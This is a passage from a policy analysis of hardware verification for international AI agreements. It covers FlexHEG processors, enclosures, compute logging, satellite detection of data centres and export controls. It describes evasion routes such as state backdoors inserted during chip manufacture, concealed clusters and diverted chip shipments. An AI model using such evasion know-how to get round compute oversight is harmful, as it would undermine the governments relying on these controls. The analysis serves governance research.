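| Enclosure that shows signs of tampering | 2 to 10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 2 to 4 person-years to study existing chips, then 10 to 40 to design a new one |
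| Reliable record of what each chip computed | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic checks of that record | 4 person-years for simple rules, 10 or more for harder ones |

If the parts fitted easily into existing servers, companies could start using them within two to four years. The most promising place for the processor is the network card, which connects an AI chip to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already fits its own network cards to Nvidia systems, so a company other than Nvidia could supply the part, but data-centre operators would have to cooperate.

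Building the processor into the AI chip would be more secure but slower. Petrie and Aarne allowed one to four years for chip makers to change their designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stopped being useful for the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which was ambitious even in April 2025. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic about one retrofitted version, estimating under two years to design and test it.

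The enclosure is the least certain part. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with the highest US rating for physical protection. No one had publicly broken any of them, but it was unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state. An enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let out far more heat than these devices do. Locks, seals and cameras, checked by inspectors, could be in use sooner.

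Keeping the record is also hard for large clusters. If each chip generated 10 kilobytes of log a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte a second, and a single device couldn't store the full log for long. The processors would have to summarise it as they went, and nobody has yet shown that they can do this for complicated rules without missing something.

No processor can verify everything about how it is used. The study acknowledges that a program that looks for security flaws may run in exactly the same way whether its owner plans to fix them or exploit them. An export rule against military use would face the same problem.

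### Two assessments from 2026

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. Physical inspection was rated currently deployable, and software location checks were rated near-term, meaning they needed engineering but no basic research. FlexHEG claims still required research and development. A system requiring several governments to approve each large training run was rated speculative.

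The rating for location checks looks slightly too cautious. A working prototype is enough for the top category on Ansari's scale, and Nvidia had confirmed four months earlier that it had built one. But the rating measures whether a mechanism exists, and evidence is missing on how often location checks wrongly flag an honest owner.

Ansari's analysis of attackers is more useful. Extracting keys chip by chip would cost even a state too much at scale. The more serious threat from a state is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, because it reaches every chip in the production run. Beijing fears such a backdoor in Nvidia's chips, and sealing the enclosure after manufacture would not prevent it. The production inspections that Aarne and Petrie describe would at least address this threat.

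Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divided the work of an international agreement into controlling the chips that inspectors know about, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding hidden chips. They concluded that finding hidden chips would fail first.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite pictures. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten put the rough minimum for reliable detection at 10,000 H100s, but warned that this figure rests on one public study and applies only if nobody is trying to hide the building. They could not rule out deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

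The remote-access rule of November 2026, which is already in force, applies to the equivalent of about 760 H100s or more, and the shipment that left Malaysia in 2024 contained about 2,400. Satellites would probably miss both quantities. BIS therefore has to track chips from the point of sale, because it is unlikely to find them again once they disappear.

The two papers seem to disagree about where the difficulty lies. Ansari considers the checks inside the chip too immature for a treaty, while Koopmanschap and Barten think governments can control known chips fairly well. The difference comes mostly from their assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten allow inspectors into every declared data centre and let them cut the power as a last resort. They leave out sovereignty and commercial objections, and do not analyse how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement. Ansari gives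 sovereignty much more weight, expecting countries that import chips to resist any mechanism that lets another state disable those chips. This view is closer to the dispute over Nvidia's chips, in which an American inspector in a Chinese data centre is hard to imagine.

### Whether anyone wants mutual inspection

Washington and Beijing have directed their demands at Nvidia rather than each other. The Chip Security Act gives Chinese officials no part in checking chips, and the CAC summoned Nvidia when it wanted an explanation of the H20. Neither government's demands include joint inspection, which FlexHEG is meant to allow. An engineer could reasonably ask why anyone should spend years developing such a processor when its likely users have shown so little interest in it.

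The study acknowledges that the proposal may look excessive for today's problems. It argues that governments may want it after a serious AI incident, and that starting then would be too late because the hardware takes years to develop. The study also predicts that partial versions would be useful without a treaty. Better physical security would help AI companies protect their models from theft, and a few trusted machines would let two countries test a model without either seeing the other's secrets.

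The case for starting research early is good, given the modest cost, but the forecast of demand is weaker. The authors expected US export controls to help pay for the first versions, and cited the strict security that the AI Diffusion Rule would have required at some foreign data centres from 2026. BIS abandoned the rule the next month. The remaining export controls create demand for location checks and customer records, which make up only the half of the design that serves Washington.

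Another reply, from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is that governments can often make up for immature technology by granting more access. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now, without waiting for new hardware. But this requires more trust between the two governments, which is harder to get than the engineering.

A smaller step would not need either government's agreement. Nvidia's chips already contain a processor, the GPU System Processor, that manages the rest of the chip and can access all of its memory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recommends encouraging companies to open such parts to public inspection. If Nvidia published the firmware's source code in a form that outsiders could rebuild and match to the signed file, Chinese engineers could read what the most privileged code on the chip does. They would still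 have to trust the circuits, but they would have much more evidence than Nvidia's assurances alone.
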